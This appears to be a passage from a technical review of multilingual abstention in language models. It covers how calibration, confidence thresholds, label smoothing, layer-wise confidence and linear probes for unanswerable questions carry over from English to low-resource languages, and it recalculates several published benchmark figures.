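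On Belebele, INSTRUCT's abstain accuracy was 0.804 in high-resource languages, 0.753 in mid-resource ones and 0.370 in low-resource ones. Token probability, which involves no fine-tuning, scored 0.803, 0.755 and 0.360. Since the two fell almost equally, the drop probably has little to do with whether trained abstention transfers across languages. The cause seems to be more basic, perhaps poor reading comprehension in the low-resource languages.

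### Lost knowledge or poor choices

For Aya on M-MMLU, the multilingual paper also reports reliable accuracy and effective reliability. Combining these with abstain accuracy shows how often the model declined and how well it chose. Effective reliability, (A − C)/N, equals (A + B)/N − (B + C)/N. The first term is q, the share of questions the model would get right, and the second is 1 minus abstain accuracy. Therefore

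q = 1 + effective reliability − abstain accuracy.

The methods share one model and one set of questions, so they should all give about the same q. Most give about 0.41 for high-resource languages and 0.34 for low-resource ones. INSTRUCT gives 0.34 for low-resource languages but only 0.32 for high-resource ones, which would mean that Aya knew less in German and French than in Tamil and Telugu. The likeliest explanation is that its printed abstain accuracy of 0.539 is wrong. With q at 0.41, its effective reliability of −0.141 implies an abstain accuracy of about 0.45. (The stated-confidence score for low-resource languages looks wrong too, since it implies a q of 0.41.)

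Coverage follows from a second identity:

coverage = effective reliability / (2 × reliable accuracy − 1).

For INSTRUCT, this gives about 95% in high-resource languages and 83% in low-resource ones. These figures are approximate because the paper reports each score as an average over languages.

Aya answered 95% of the questions in high-resource languages, so its abstain accuracy there was only slightly higher than its accuracy on the questions (q). Corrected abstain accuracy falls from about 0.45 in high-resource languages to 0.40 in low-resource ones, while q falls from 0.41 to 0.34. Aya's lower knowledge in low-resource languages is enough to account for the whole fall in abstain accuracy. If it had declined the same shares of its right and wrong answers in both groups, its abstain accuracy in the low-resource group would have been about 0.39.

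Its choice of questions to decline still got worse. In high-resource languages it declined roughly 8% of the questions it would have got wrong and 1% of those it would have got right. That is very little abstention, but most of it was justified. In low-resource languages the shares were 17% and 15%, and declining at random would make them equal. The same calculation for other methods in low-resource languages gives:

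| Aya-13B, M-MMLU, low-resource languages | Coverage (%) | Would-be errors declined, d (%) | Would-be right answers declined, f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | almost 100 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Back-translation | 89 | 12 | 9 |
| INSTRUCT | 83 | 17 | 15 |
| Temperature scaling | 65 | 38 | 28 |
| Token probability | 54 | 50 | 38 |
| Conflict | 37 | 65 | 60 |
| Self-consistency | 24 | 77 | 72 |

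Token probability separates right answers from wrong ones best, but the gap is only 12 points. Self-consistency shows how abstain accuracy can mislead. In the low-resource languages, it declined about three-quarters of all questions, almost regardless of whether Aya could answer them. Because Aya would have got most of them wrong, the method still scored 0.607, close to its 0.609 in high-resource languages, which made its abstention look robust.

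Declining every question would have scored about 0.66, higher than any method in the study. The multilingual feedback method that Feng and colleagues propose scored 0.635.

For Aya, the fall in INSTRUCT's headline score is therefore weak evidence about transfer, and the accompanying loss of discrimination is more worrying. The paper gives these extra scores only for Aya, so it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-4's much larger fall in abstain accuracy, 0.316 on M-MMLU, came from lost knowledge and how much from poor choices about when to abstain.

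### Carrying an English decision into another language

A developer could also let the model decide in English whether to answer, then apply that decision in the user's language, as the back-translation method does. With GPT-4, this method scored highest of the existing methods in low-resource languages on both M-MMLU (0.621) and M-Hellaswag (0.576). In Telugu it scored 0.620 and 0.555, compared with 0.481 and 0.272 for INSTRUCT. So at least one strong model made more useful decisions about questions in low-resource languages by considering them in English.

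Aya showed no similar gain. Its back-translation score in low-resource languages was 0.390, slightly lower than INSTRUCT's. The method also has a built-in limit. When the model can answer a question correctly only in English, even a perfect decision made in English will lead it to answer in Telugu.

Feng and colleagues measured how often a model's decisions to answer or abstain agree when the same questions are asked in groups of three languages. They used their own multilingual feedback method to decide when to abstain. Their main measure appears to be the share of questions the model declined in two or more languages, among those it declined in at least one. Their alternative measure is the share of all questions that the model declined in all three languages or in none.

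| Group of three languages | Declined in two or more (%) | Same decision in all three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 74.5 | 23.1 |
| Unrelated | 48.1 | 20.9 |
| High-resource | 70.5 | 32.1 |
| Low-resource | 48.4 | 16.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that decisions transfer only somewhat, and mainly between closely related, high-resource languages. They say the alternative measure supports this conclusion. It does point the same way, but the difference between related and unrelated languages is only about 2 points on that measure, down from 26.

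Much of the first contrast could come from how often the model declined to answer. If it declined questions at random, at a rate of 65% in each of three languages, about 75% of the questions declined in at least one language would be declined in two or more. At a rate of 43%, the figure would be 49%. These figures assume no shared judgment between languages, yet they are close to the results for related and unrelated languages, respectively.

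The alternative measure also has a chance level. If the model chose at random, with even odds, whether to answer each question in each language, it would make the same decision in all three languages 25% of the time. If it declined at random at any other rate shared by the three languages, its decisions would agree more often. Only the high-resource group exceeds 25%. The other groups could fall below 25% if the model declined far more often in one language than in another. Such a difference would suggest that the threshold had shifted between languages.

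When a model knows different things in different languages, it should not always decline the same questions in each. To judge whether its decisions carry over properly, one would compare how much the questions it declines overlap between languages with how much the questions it gets wrong overlap. The gap in knowledge also depends on the subject. Feng and colleagues found the widest differences in abstain accuracy between high- and low-resource languages on topics such as US history, European history and US foreign policy, and the narrowest on topics such as high school physics, electrical engineering and logical fallacies.

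### Questions that a supplied text cannot answer

A cleaner test of English-only training covers a different kind of abstention, in which the model must notice when a passage does not contain the answer. In *Cross-Lingual Extractive Question Answering with Unanswerable Questions*, Gorodissky, Sulem and Roth (2025) trained models on SQuAD 2.0, an English collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage does not answer. The model has to copy out the answer or report that there is none. At test time, either the question or the passage was in another language, and the other was in English.

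The researchers built two test sets. The first, miXQuAD, covers 12 languages, including English, Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Thai and Turkish. With English questions and translated passages, each language has 1,190 answerable and 882 unanswerable questions. The second, MLQA-IDK, covers seven languages. To make its questions unanswerable, the researchers swapped names or replaced a word with its opposite. In a manual check of 100 altered questions, 7% were faulty. The researchers translated questions with Google Translate and dropped any whose meaning had changed too much when translated back into English.

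The results below are for English questions about passages in the 12 languages. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, the model is scored as correct only if it gives no answer.

| Model | Use of English examples | Answerable (F1) | Unanswerable (F1) | All (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, 168 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 34.1 | 86.1 | 56.2 |
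| XLM-RoBERTa, 279 million | Fine-tuning | 45.5 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| mDeBERTa, 276 million | Fine-tuning | 52.3 | 79.0 | 63.6 |
| mT5-large, 1.2 billion | Fine-tuning | 50.6 | 82.2 | 64.0 |
| Aya-101, 13 billion | Three examples in the prompt | 67.9 | 35.2 | 53.9 |
| Aya-101, 13 billion | Three examples and a hint | 66.7 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Aya-101, 13 billion | Fine-tuning | over 67.9 | over 82.2 | 81.2 |

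Aya-101, which Feng and colleagues call Aya-13B, became much better at both answering and declining to answer across the 12 languages after fine-tuning on English alone. This is the strongest evidence so far that training a model to decline in English can carry over to other languages, at least for this kind of question.

Gorodissky and colleagues interpret the small models' results as skill at recognizing unanswerable questions, but the results could also mean that the models decline too readily. A model that always reported no answer would score 100 on unanswerable questions and 0 on answerable ones. mBERT scored 86.1 and 34.1, which is partway toward that pattern. If a small model trained in English often fails to match an English question to a Thai passage, it will report that the answer is missing when it is there. In a test with only unanswerable questions, that failure would look like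 successful transfer.

The hint in the table is a line in the prompt mentioning that the passage might not contain the answer. It raised Aya's score on unanswerable questions by almost 20 points and lowered its score on answerable ones by about one point. GPT-4o-mini's score on unanswerable questions rose from 5.0 to 60.2. The plain prompt already included an example of an unanswerable question, so the example alone did not produce these gains. As with the false premises that Xiao and colleagues studied, the models could apparently detect the problem but needed a hint to act on it. Asking the models to translate the question first hurt performance. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score on answerable questions dropped from 49.6 to 31.0.

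Fine-tuning also made the models more certain overall but narrowed the difference in confidence between their correct and incorrect predictions. A confidence threshold set after the training would therefore be less useful for telling them apart.

Declining to answer because a passage lacks the answer is easier to transfer to other languages than declining for lack of knowledge. Whether a passage contains the answer doesn't depend on the model, so if the translation is good, a question labeled "unanswerable" in English keeps the correct label in Hindi for every model. That isn't true of labels that record which questions one model can answer in English. The task is also simpler, because the model is given the passage and only has to compare it with the question, whereas without a passage it has to judge its own memory.

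The setup favors English in other ways. Either the question or the passage is always in English, and the models did better when it was the passage. miXQuAD and MLQA-IDK include none of the seven languages that Feng and colleagues class as low-resource, but Gorodissky and colleagues report that their models also held up on XTREME-UP, an open-domain test that includes low-resource languages. They detected refusals from prompted models by searching for phrases such as "no answer" and "not enough information", so a refusal in English counted.

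### Truthfulness training in one language

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) used it to study how training in one language affects others, along with three benchmarks that test science reasoning, common sense and general knowledge. All four exist in the same 11 languages, including English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali.

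They fine-tuned nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each on one benchmark in one language at a time. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then tested each fine-tuned model on every benchmark in every language and repeated each run with three random seeds. The questions were split into training and test sets the same way in all languages, so no model was tested on a translation of a question it had trained on.

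Training on a benchmark in one language raised scores on the same benchmark in the other languages by an average of 1.25 percentage points, about 62% of the gain in the training language. Scores rose in 66% of cases and fell by at least one point in 7%. Training on a different benchmark helped less, by about 0.8 points, and hurt scores more often. Training on TruthfulQA produced the largest gains across languages in all three model families.

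Training in other languages helped some languages much less than others. Romance languages gained an average of 1.52 points, Germanic languages 1.38, and Hindi and Bengali 0.72. Bengali gained the least. Training in English helped it most, ahead of training in Hindi, its closer relative. Transfer tended to be weaker between languages whose syntax differed more. These averages combine all four benchmarks, so they don't show how much truthfulness training in particular helped Bengali.

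Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, was the most vulnerable to training on other tasks. A developer who trains a model for truthfulness and then fine-tunes it for something else may undo some of the truthfulness training, whichever language the later training uses.

None of this training taught a model to say "I don't know". A model can improve on TruthfulQA by no longer repeating misconceptions, without declining to answer any questions. Many correct answers in this benchmark deny a common belief, so a model could also improve on the Spanish version by learning to favor denials, without getting any better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly in Spanish. Popular misconceptions also stay much the same in translation, so the training does not have to account for differences in what a model knows in each language.

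When a model writes its own replies to TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark separately measures whether replies are informative. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tests existing models on TruthfulQA in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and uninformative replies affected its scores.

Suppose a model gives 60 true answers, 30 false ones and 10 uninformative replies to 100 questions in English. In Basque it gives 35 true answers, 30 false ones and 35 uninformative replies. If uninformative replies count as truthful, it scores 70% for truth in both languages, though a Basque speaker gets far fewer useful answers. The 25 extra refusals in Basque might be sensible, if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, or they might be false abstentions, if it would have answered correctly. Neither the truth score nor a count of informative replies distinguishes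 these cases.

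## What English-heavy tuning does to confidence in other languages

A confidence threshold chosen in English works in Telugu only if the same confidence means about the same chance of being right in both languages. Training that has nothing to do with abstention can still break this match. Most assistants go through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and suitable replies, and many of those examples are in English.

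The model in the earlier example can answer 70 of 100 questions in English and 40 in Telugu. It answers when its confidence is at least 0.75, and the scoring rule for that threshold deducts three points for a wrong answer. The table shows a well-calibrated English case and two ways Telugu could differ.

| Case | More confident group | Less confident group | Answered | Wrong answers given | Score |
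|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 at 0.9, 54 right | 40 at 0.4, 16 right | 60 | 6 | +36 |
| Telugu, overconfident | 60 at 0.9, 36 right | 40 at 0.4, 4 right | 60 | 24 | −36 |
| Telugu, underconfident | 30 at 0.6, 27 right | 70 at 0.2, 13 right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the overconfident case, answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, and the model gives four times as many wrong answers as in English. No threshold would bring its score above zero, because even its more confident answers are right less than 75% of the time. In the underconfident case, the model declines every question, including 30 where it would get 27 right. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for Telugu would lead it to answer those 30 questions and raise its score to +18.

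### Confidence before and after instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues measured how instruction tuning changes confidence in dozens of languages. They tuned each of the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on one of three public collections of instructions and replies: Alpaca, OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture. They describe this data as coming from high-resource languages.

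The models' test questions came from two multilingual versions of the MMLU exam. Global MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX has about 12,000 questions, with up to ten options per question, in each of 29 languages. Within each version, the questions are the same in every language. A model's confidence was the probability of its chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 1.

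Averaged over the 42 languages of Global MMLU, calibration error rose in all nine combinations of model and tuning data. It rose from 5% to 19–32% for Gemma, from 2% to 7–16% for Llama, and from 4% to 5–19% for Mistral. Accuracy fell in one combination and rose by less than five points in the others. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-ProX, where Mistral's calibration error fell slightly with two of the three tuning datasets.

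The next table shows Global MMLU results for three languages, before and after tuning on OpenHermes. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error, both in percent. The "smoothed" rows show models tuned with label smoothing, which changes the training targets.

| Model | English | Bengali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 46.1 / 3.2 | 30.1 / 6.9 | 27.6 / 6.8 |
| Tuned | 52.9 / 31.1 | 33.2 / 37.3 | 29.6 / 24.0 |
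| Tuned, smoothed | 52.3 / 4.5 | 33.3 / 4.6 | 29.0 / 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 57.6 / 2.2 | 27.7 / 7.0 | 26.5 / 6.9 |
| Tuned | 59.0 / 7.1 | 29.1 / 4.2 | 28.9 / 6.4 |
| Tuned, smoothed | 58.4 / 2.2 | 30.6 / 4.9 | 28.5 / 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 60.3 / 2.0 | 37.5 / 2.7 | 30.8 / 5.2 |
| Tuned | 62.7 / 7.4 | 37.9 / 8.6 | 31.0 / 5.4 |
| Tuned, smoothed | 62.4 / 1.4 | 37.7 / 2.9 | 31.1 / 6.5 |

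Yoruba, a West African language, does not appear in the tuning data, according to Huang and colleagues. After tuning, Gemma's accuracy in Yoruba rose by two points, to just above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Its calibration error more than tripled because its confidence rose much more than its accuracy.

Tuning also worsened calibration in English, which the tuning data included. In all nine combinations, calibration error rose more in English than in Yoruba. For a developer who wants a single threshold, the difference between languages matters most. If tuning inflates confidence equally in every language, a stricter threshold chosen on English questions will correct for it in all of them. After tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma's error was 31% in English and 37% in Bengali, so the two languages probably shared much of the inflation.

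Huang and colleagues did not tune matching versions on multilingual data, so their results can't show whether English-heavy data caused the rise or whether instruction tuning in any language would have done the same. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, which would harm calibration, but they did not test this explanation.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a target probability of 1 and every other token a target of 0. The model can always lower its loss by becoming more certain. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens:

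target for token k = (1 − β) × [1 if k is correct, otherwise 0] + β / K

With four possible tokens and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. The model's loss is about 0.35 when its probabilities match these targets and rises to about 0.44 if it gives the correct token 0.99, so training no longer rewards near-certainty. A real vocabulary is far larger, so each wrong token's share is tiny.

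Smoothing changes only the targets in the existing instruction data, so it requires no text in Yoruba or Bengali. Smoothing with β = 0.1 during tuning on OpenHermes barely changed accuracy but cut the average calibration error on Global MMLU from 31.7% to 4.4% for Gemma, from 7.1% to 3.2% for Llama and from 5.3% to 4.3% for Mistral.

Smoothing helped less with Alpaca, cutting Gemma's average error only from 24.2% to 17.0%. In Amharic, it raised Mistral's error from 14.4% to 20.4%, and doubling β to 0.2 raised it to 32.1%. The stronger smoothing also cut Mistral's English accuracy from 54.4% to 46.9%.

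Huang and colleagues measured calibration but not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so even a low calibration error in Yoruba would not show that a model can identify which questions to decline.

### Eight models inside and outside English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU in 15 languages, including English, and on Belebele's reading questions in 122 language variants. The table gives their MMMLU results. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 50% means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

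| Model | Calibration error, English (%) | Calibration error, other languages (%) | Ranking score, English (%) | Ranking score, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
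| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

LLaMA3, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, has the widest gap in calibration. Outside English, its average confidence was 34.5%, lower than its accuracy of 41.2%. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it would decline 26% of the questions it could answer correctly in English, compared with 79% in other languages overall and 94% in Yoruba.

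Part of this low confidence may be uncertainty about the form of the reply. If the four answer letters had all the probability, the most likely one would have at least 25%, but LLaMA3's average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens.

There is also reason for some caution about the 23.1% figure. LLaMA3 scored below chance in Chinese, and Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration in such cases. Leaving Chinese out lowers the average only to about 22%. But the 41.9% calibration error they report for Chinese is hard to reconcile with an average confidence and accuracy that differ by 0.1 points. The drop in ranking scores is more reliable evidence because it appears in all eight models. It also means that adjusting the threshold can't fully restore English-level performance.

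### Better confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally produces its output from the last one. Zhou and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the earlier layers and recorded the probability of the model's final answer at each layer. This gave them one confidence score per layer without changing the answers or training a probe.

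In English, LLaMA3's calibration was best at the last of its 32 layers. In most other languages it was best a little earlier, between layer 24 and the end. Taking confidence from layer 29 cut calibration error by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but made calibration slightly worse in English. All the model families examined this way showed a similar pattern, as did a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

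On separate test questions, using the single best layer lowered LLaMA3's average error from 22.4% to 14.3% and raised its ranking score from 64.1% to 71.4%. The main method, LACE, averages all the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in a given language, and it lowered LLaMA3's error to 6.0%. For Aya, LACE cut the error from 24.4% to 11.4% but left the ranking score at about 68%, so it would help a developer set Aya's threshold without making the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

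LACE needs labeled questions in each language, though 500 were enough to select nearly the same layers as 1,000. It also works from outside the model, while a model that writes its own refusals produces them through its last layer. Better information in layer 29 would therefore not automatically make the model decline the right questions in Hindi.

### Whether English-centered training is to blame

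Zhou and colleagues propose that English-dominated training specializes the last layer for English, which harms confidence in other languages. The layer results fit this account. So does LLaMA3's wide gap, because its developers concentrated on English in the later stages of training. But the researchers compared different finished models, not the same model before and after tuning, so their results cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of pretraining.

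Several of the findings suggest that pretraining affects how calibration varies by language. On Belebele, LLaMA3's confidence was generally less reliable in languages with less text on the web. The gap in calibration error was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, which was pretrained on 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was pretrained on 119, although the two models differ in other ways. A multilingual focus did not guarantee good calibration, however. Aya's developers prioritized covering many languages, but the model was overconfident in all of them, including English.

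The direction of the error also varies between studies. Huang and colleagues found that tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more overconfident, while the instruction-tuned version that Zhou and colleagues tested was underconfident outside English. The two teams used different tuning data, prompts and ways of computing confidence. Knowing that a model was tuned mostly in English is therefore not enough to predict whether it will answer too often or decline too often in Telugu.

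The same model can err in opposite directions on different tasks. Zhou and colleagues also had LLaMA3 write its own answers and computed confidence in four ways. Average calibration error was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages on short factual questions, and 14.7% and 30.1% on mathematics problems. In Bengali, LLaMA3 solved only 18% of the mathematics problems, and two of the confidence measures had calibration errors of 66% and 69%. With accuracy that low, errors that large are possible only if confidence was far too high. Both measures average over the tokens of a whole solution, so they may reflect fluent writing more than a correct result. LACE also helped less with written answers to factual questions, reducing the error outside English from 25.7% to 21.1% but raising it in English from 15.5% to 18.2%.

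### The cost of an English threshold in newer models

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) measured what happens when a developer keeps the English threshold for other languages. The study tested 25 leading open models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, that developers outside the study had fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a question. Software uses such "decision models" to choose a tool, classify a request or block harmful content, and it can abstain or pass the question on when the top probability is too low. The study compared English with 13 other languages on matching questions.

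Accuracy fell in every model and every language, by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8 points. For each model, Du and colleagues then found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of its accepted English answers were right, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. There, accepted answers were right 92.6% of the time on average, including 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil.

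With the English threshold, the models answered about 80 of every 100 questions in Tamil and got 8 wrong. In English they answered about 85 and got 4 wrong. A threshold fitted to Tamil restored 95% accuracy but cut the number answered to 60. That meant about 5 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. So many right answers were lost because confidence ranked answers less well in Tamil, with a ranking score of 85.3% compared with 89.5% for the same questions in English. Du and colleagues could set a language's threshold fairly accurately with 200 labeled questions, which gave 94.7% accuracy on average.

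The mismatch was larger for knowledge questions, the kind most relevant to saying "I don't know". Outside English, accuracy on them fell by 6.5 points, but confidence fell by only 3.3. In Tamil, confidence fell 8.4 points less than accuracy. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points.

Testing on machine-translated questions can hide the problem. On human-translated questions, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and overconfidence grew by 1.9. On questions that Du and colleagues translated with a language model, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points and overconfidence did not grow. Some of that contrast came from differences in tasks and languages, so they also compared two translations of the same questions. In Tamil, the models got 83.5% of Belebele questions right in the human translation and 92.6% in the machine translation. A developer who tests abstention in Tamil with a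 language model's translation of an English test could wrongly conclude that the English threshold works there.

### Base model and post-training

Du and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in these results came from the language, the base model and later fine-tuning. Language accounted for 60% of the variation in lost accuracy, the base model for 34%, and fine-tuning differences among models built on the same base for only 3%. For the growth in overconfidence, language accounted for 42%, the base model for 20% and fine-tuning for 22%. Fine-tuning thus had little effect on how much accuracy a model lost outside English, but about as much effect as the base model on how much its overconfidence grew.

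They then fine-tuned three base models on 24,000 questions, all in English. "Excess confidence" in the table is the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence, in points, averaged over the 13 languages.

| Base model | Excess confidence, untuned | Excess confidence, English-only tuning | Tamil accuracy loss, untuned | Tamil accuracy loss, English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
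| Qwen3.8 27B | 2.5 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 16.3 | 15.3 |

The models had the confidence problem before this tuning, and English-only tuning reduced it. Du and colleagues treat differences below one point as noise, so the change for Gemma is inconclusive, but the changes for the two Qwen models are large enough to count. This is the best available evidence against a simple version of the claim that tuning in English ruins confidence in other languages.

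The decision-model result does not contradict Huang and colleagues outright, because the two teams trained for different purposes. Training on general instruction data teaches a model to imitate replies. The decision-model training used questions with known answers, and its loss was lowest when the probability the model gave each option matched how often that option was right. The purpose of the tuning may therefore matter more than its language.

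Label smoothing did not help in this setting. In one comparison, excess confidence was 1.8 points with smoothing and 1.1 without, a difference within the noise. Smoothing may reduce overconfidence in every language without removing the gap between languages.

### From measured confidence to trained refusals

Almost all these results come from multiple-choice tests, and none of the tuning taught a model to decline. Huang and colleagues used general instruction data, and in Du and colleagues' setup, software outside the model applies the threshold. The results show how well an English threshold works on probabilities measured in Tamil, but not whether a model trained on English refusals would decline at the same probability in Tamil, or whether it would write the refusal in Tamil.

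Confidence plausibly affects refusal, since Kumaran and colleagues could make a model decline more or less often in English by shifting its internal confidence. If this is also true in Tamil, a model that is overconfident in Tamil will answer questions it should decline, even if its English training went well. But English abstention training might make the model's confidence in other languages more accurate rather than less, because its targets, like those in the decision-model training and unlike general instruction data, depend on whether the model's answers are right.

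## Whether one internal signal of not knowing serves several languages

For English abstention training to work in Thai, the model's internal signal of not knowing has to work there too. Researchers look for this signal with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe can detect information that doesn't appear in the model's replies or output probabilities.

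### Applying an English probe to Thai

At each layer, a model represents every token of a question as a long list of numbers. To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on labeled questions, save the numbers for one token (usually the last) at one layer, and fit weights that separate the labels:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved list, w holds one weight for each number in it, and p is the estimated probability that the question is answerable. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and b sets the point along it where the prediction switches between answerable and unanswerable. Fitting w and b does not change the language model.

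To test transfer, researchers keep w and b from English and apply them to Thai questions. Either the threshold or the signal can fail to transfer. Suppose that, before the σ function, answerable questions score about +2 in English and unanswerable ones about −2, but in Thai they score about +7 and +3. The probe then labels every Thai question answerable, although its direction still separates the two groups. Lowering b by 5 corrects the labels. If both Thai groups instead score about 0, no change to b will help. Accuracy falls in both cases, but the ranking score falls only in the second.

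A probe trained in one language can also fail in another because even a probe trained in that second language would find little signal. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes to detect grammatical errors in 17 languages and found that they transferred less well between less similar languages (correlation −0.66). But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than chance even in the language they were trained on. Without those four languages the correlation was −0.47, although dropping them also removed most of the least similar languages. A test of an English probe in Thai therefore needs a probe trained in Thai for comparison.

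### False premises, invented names and false statements

Xiao and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, using three datasets:

| Dataset | What the probe has to separate | Languages | Size per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | Questions with true and false premises | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao | 1,200 questions |
| SeaRefuse | Questions about real and invented entities | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | About 1,200 test questions |
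| TrueFalseMultiLang | True and false statements | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai | 6,085 statements |

For FreshQAParallel, annotators reversed the premise of each question in an existing English set. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" became "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" A question about the age of a childless actor's second child counts as having a false premise, but a question about how many children he has does not, because "none" is an answer. GPT-4o translated the questions, and linguists checked them.

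Xiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and language, then tested it in every other language. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Transfer peaked in the middle layers of Llama and in somewhat later layers of Qwen, then weakened toward the output. This fits a common account in which a model processes the user's language, then works in a representation that languages share, then returns to the user's language to write.

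Even at the best layer, the English probe's accuracy on false premises fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Chance is 50%, so the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Part of the drop would probably remain even with perfect transfer, because probes trained and tested in a high-resource language are more accurate than those trained and tested in a low-resource one. Probes trained in every other language also transferred worst to Khmer, while probes trained in Khmer did about equally well in all languages. Xiao and colleagues infer that the features a probe needs in Khmer also exist in English, but that English activations contain other features that Khmer lacks, which an English probe can depend on.

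On SeaRefuse, probes on Qwen2.5-7B were 93% to 97% accurate, depending on the language. Some of that accuracy may reflect style, because GPT-4o wrote about five-sixths of the unanswerable test questions, while the answerable ones came from existing datasets. A classifier trained on the wording alone could help check this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained one on an earlier collection of true and false statements and found wording close to useless on most of it. In one transfer test, the wording classifier scored 50%, compared with 96% and 99% for probes on two Llama 2 models. SeaRefuse would need its own check.

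Xiao and colleagues found a direction that separated the true statements from the false ones across all eight languages and six topics. But they fitted it to data from all the languages at once, so their result shows that a shared direction exists, not that a probe trained only on English would find it. Even within English, a probe can learn the wrong direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes that were almost perfect on simple statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified almost all the negated versions.

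### Aligning the languages

Xiao and colleagues also tried to adapt the activations in one language to a probe trained in another, without retraining the model. Let x be the activations for a Khmer question, written as a row, and let μ_en and μ_km be the average activations for English and Khmer training questions. Mean shifting moves the Khmer activations by the difference:

x′ = x + (μ_en − μ_km)

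Linear projection uses translated pairs. If each row of X_en holds the activations for an English question, and the same row of X_km those for its Khmer translation, the method finds the matrix W that best maps one onto the other:

W = argmin ‖X_en − X_km W‖², and then x′ = xW

The double bars mean the sum of all squared differences. A few hundred pairs were enough.

Mean shifting recovered much of the lost accuracy, especially in early layers. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised average transfer accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% at layer 4, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18. At layer 18, it worked about as well when the averages came from unrelated questions in each language, so a developer would not need translations.

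For a linear probe, the effect of mean shifting is easy to identify. The shifted score is

w · x′ + b = w · x + [b + w · (μ_en − μ_km)]

Mean shifting changes only the constant term in a probe's score, so it can't alter how the probe ranks questions within a language. All the accuracy it recovers had therefore been lost to a misplaced threshold. At layer 4, where the probes looked almost useless across languages, their directions already captured much of the signal.

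Linear projection changes the direction too, and it nearly closed the remaining gap. In Qwen2.5-14B, a Malay probe reached 88.2% on projected Khmer questions, and a Thai probe reached 86.6% on projected Lao ones. Both did better than the probes trained in Khmer and Lao themselves. Xiao and colleagues take projection's success as evidence that differences between languages have a simple linear structure.

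Applying the English probe's weights to a projected Khmer question gives the same result as fitting a new Khmer regression to the English probe's scores on the matching training questions. If the same questions were used to train the probe and to fit the projection W, as the paper's notation implies, those scores nearly reproduce the labels, and projection comes close to training a Khmer probe on labeled Khmer questions. Its success shows that Khmer activations contain the signal, but is weaker evidence about whether the signal takes the same form as in English.

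For ordinary knowledge, projection would risk teaching the probe to mark Khmer questions as answerable when the model knows the answers only in English, just as reusing English labels would.

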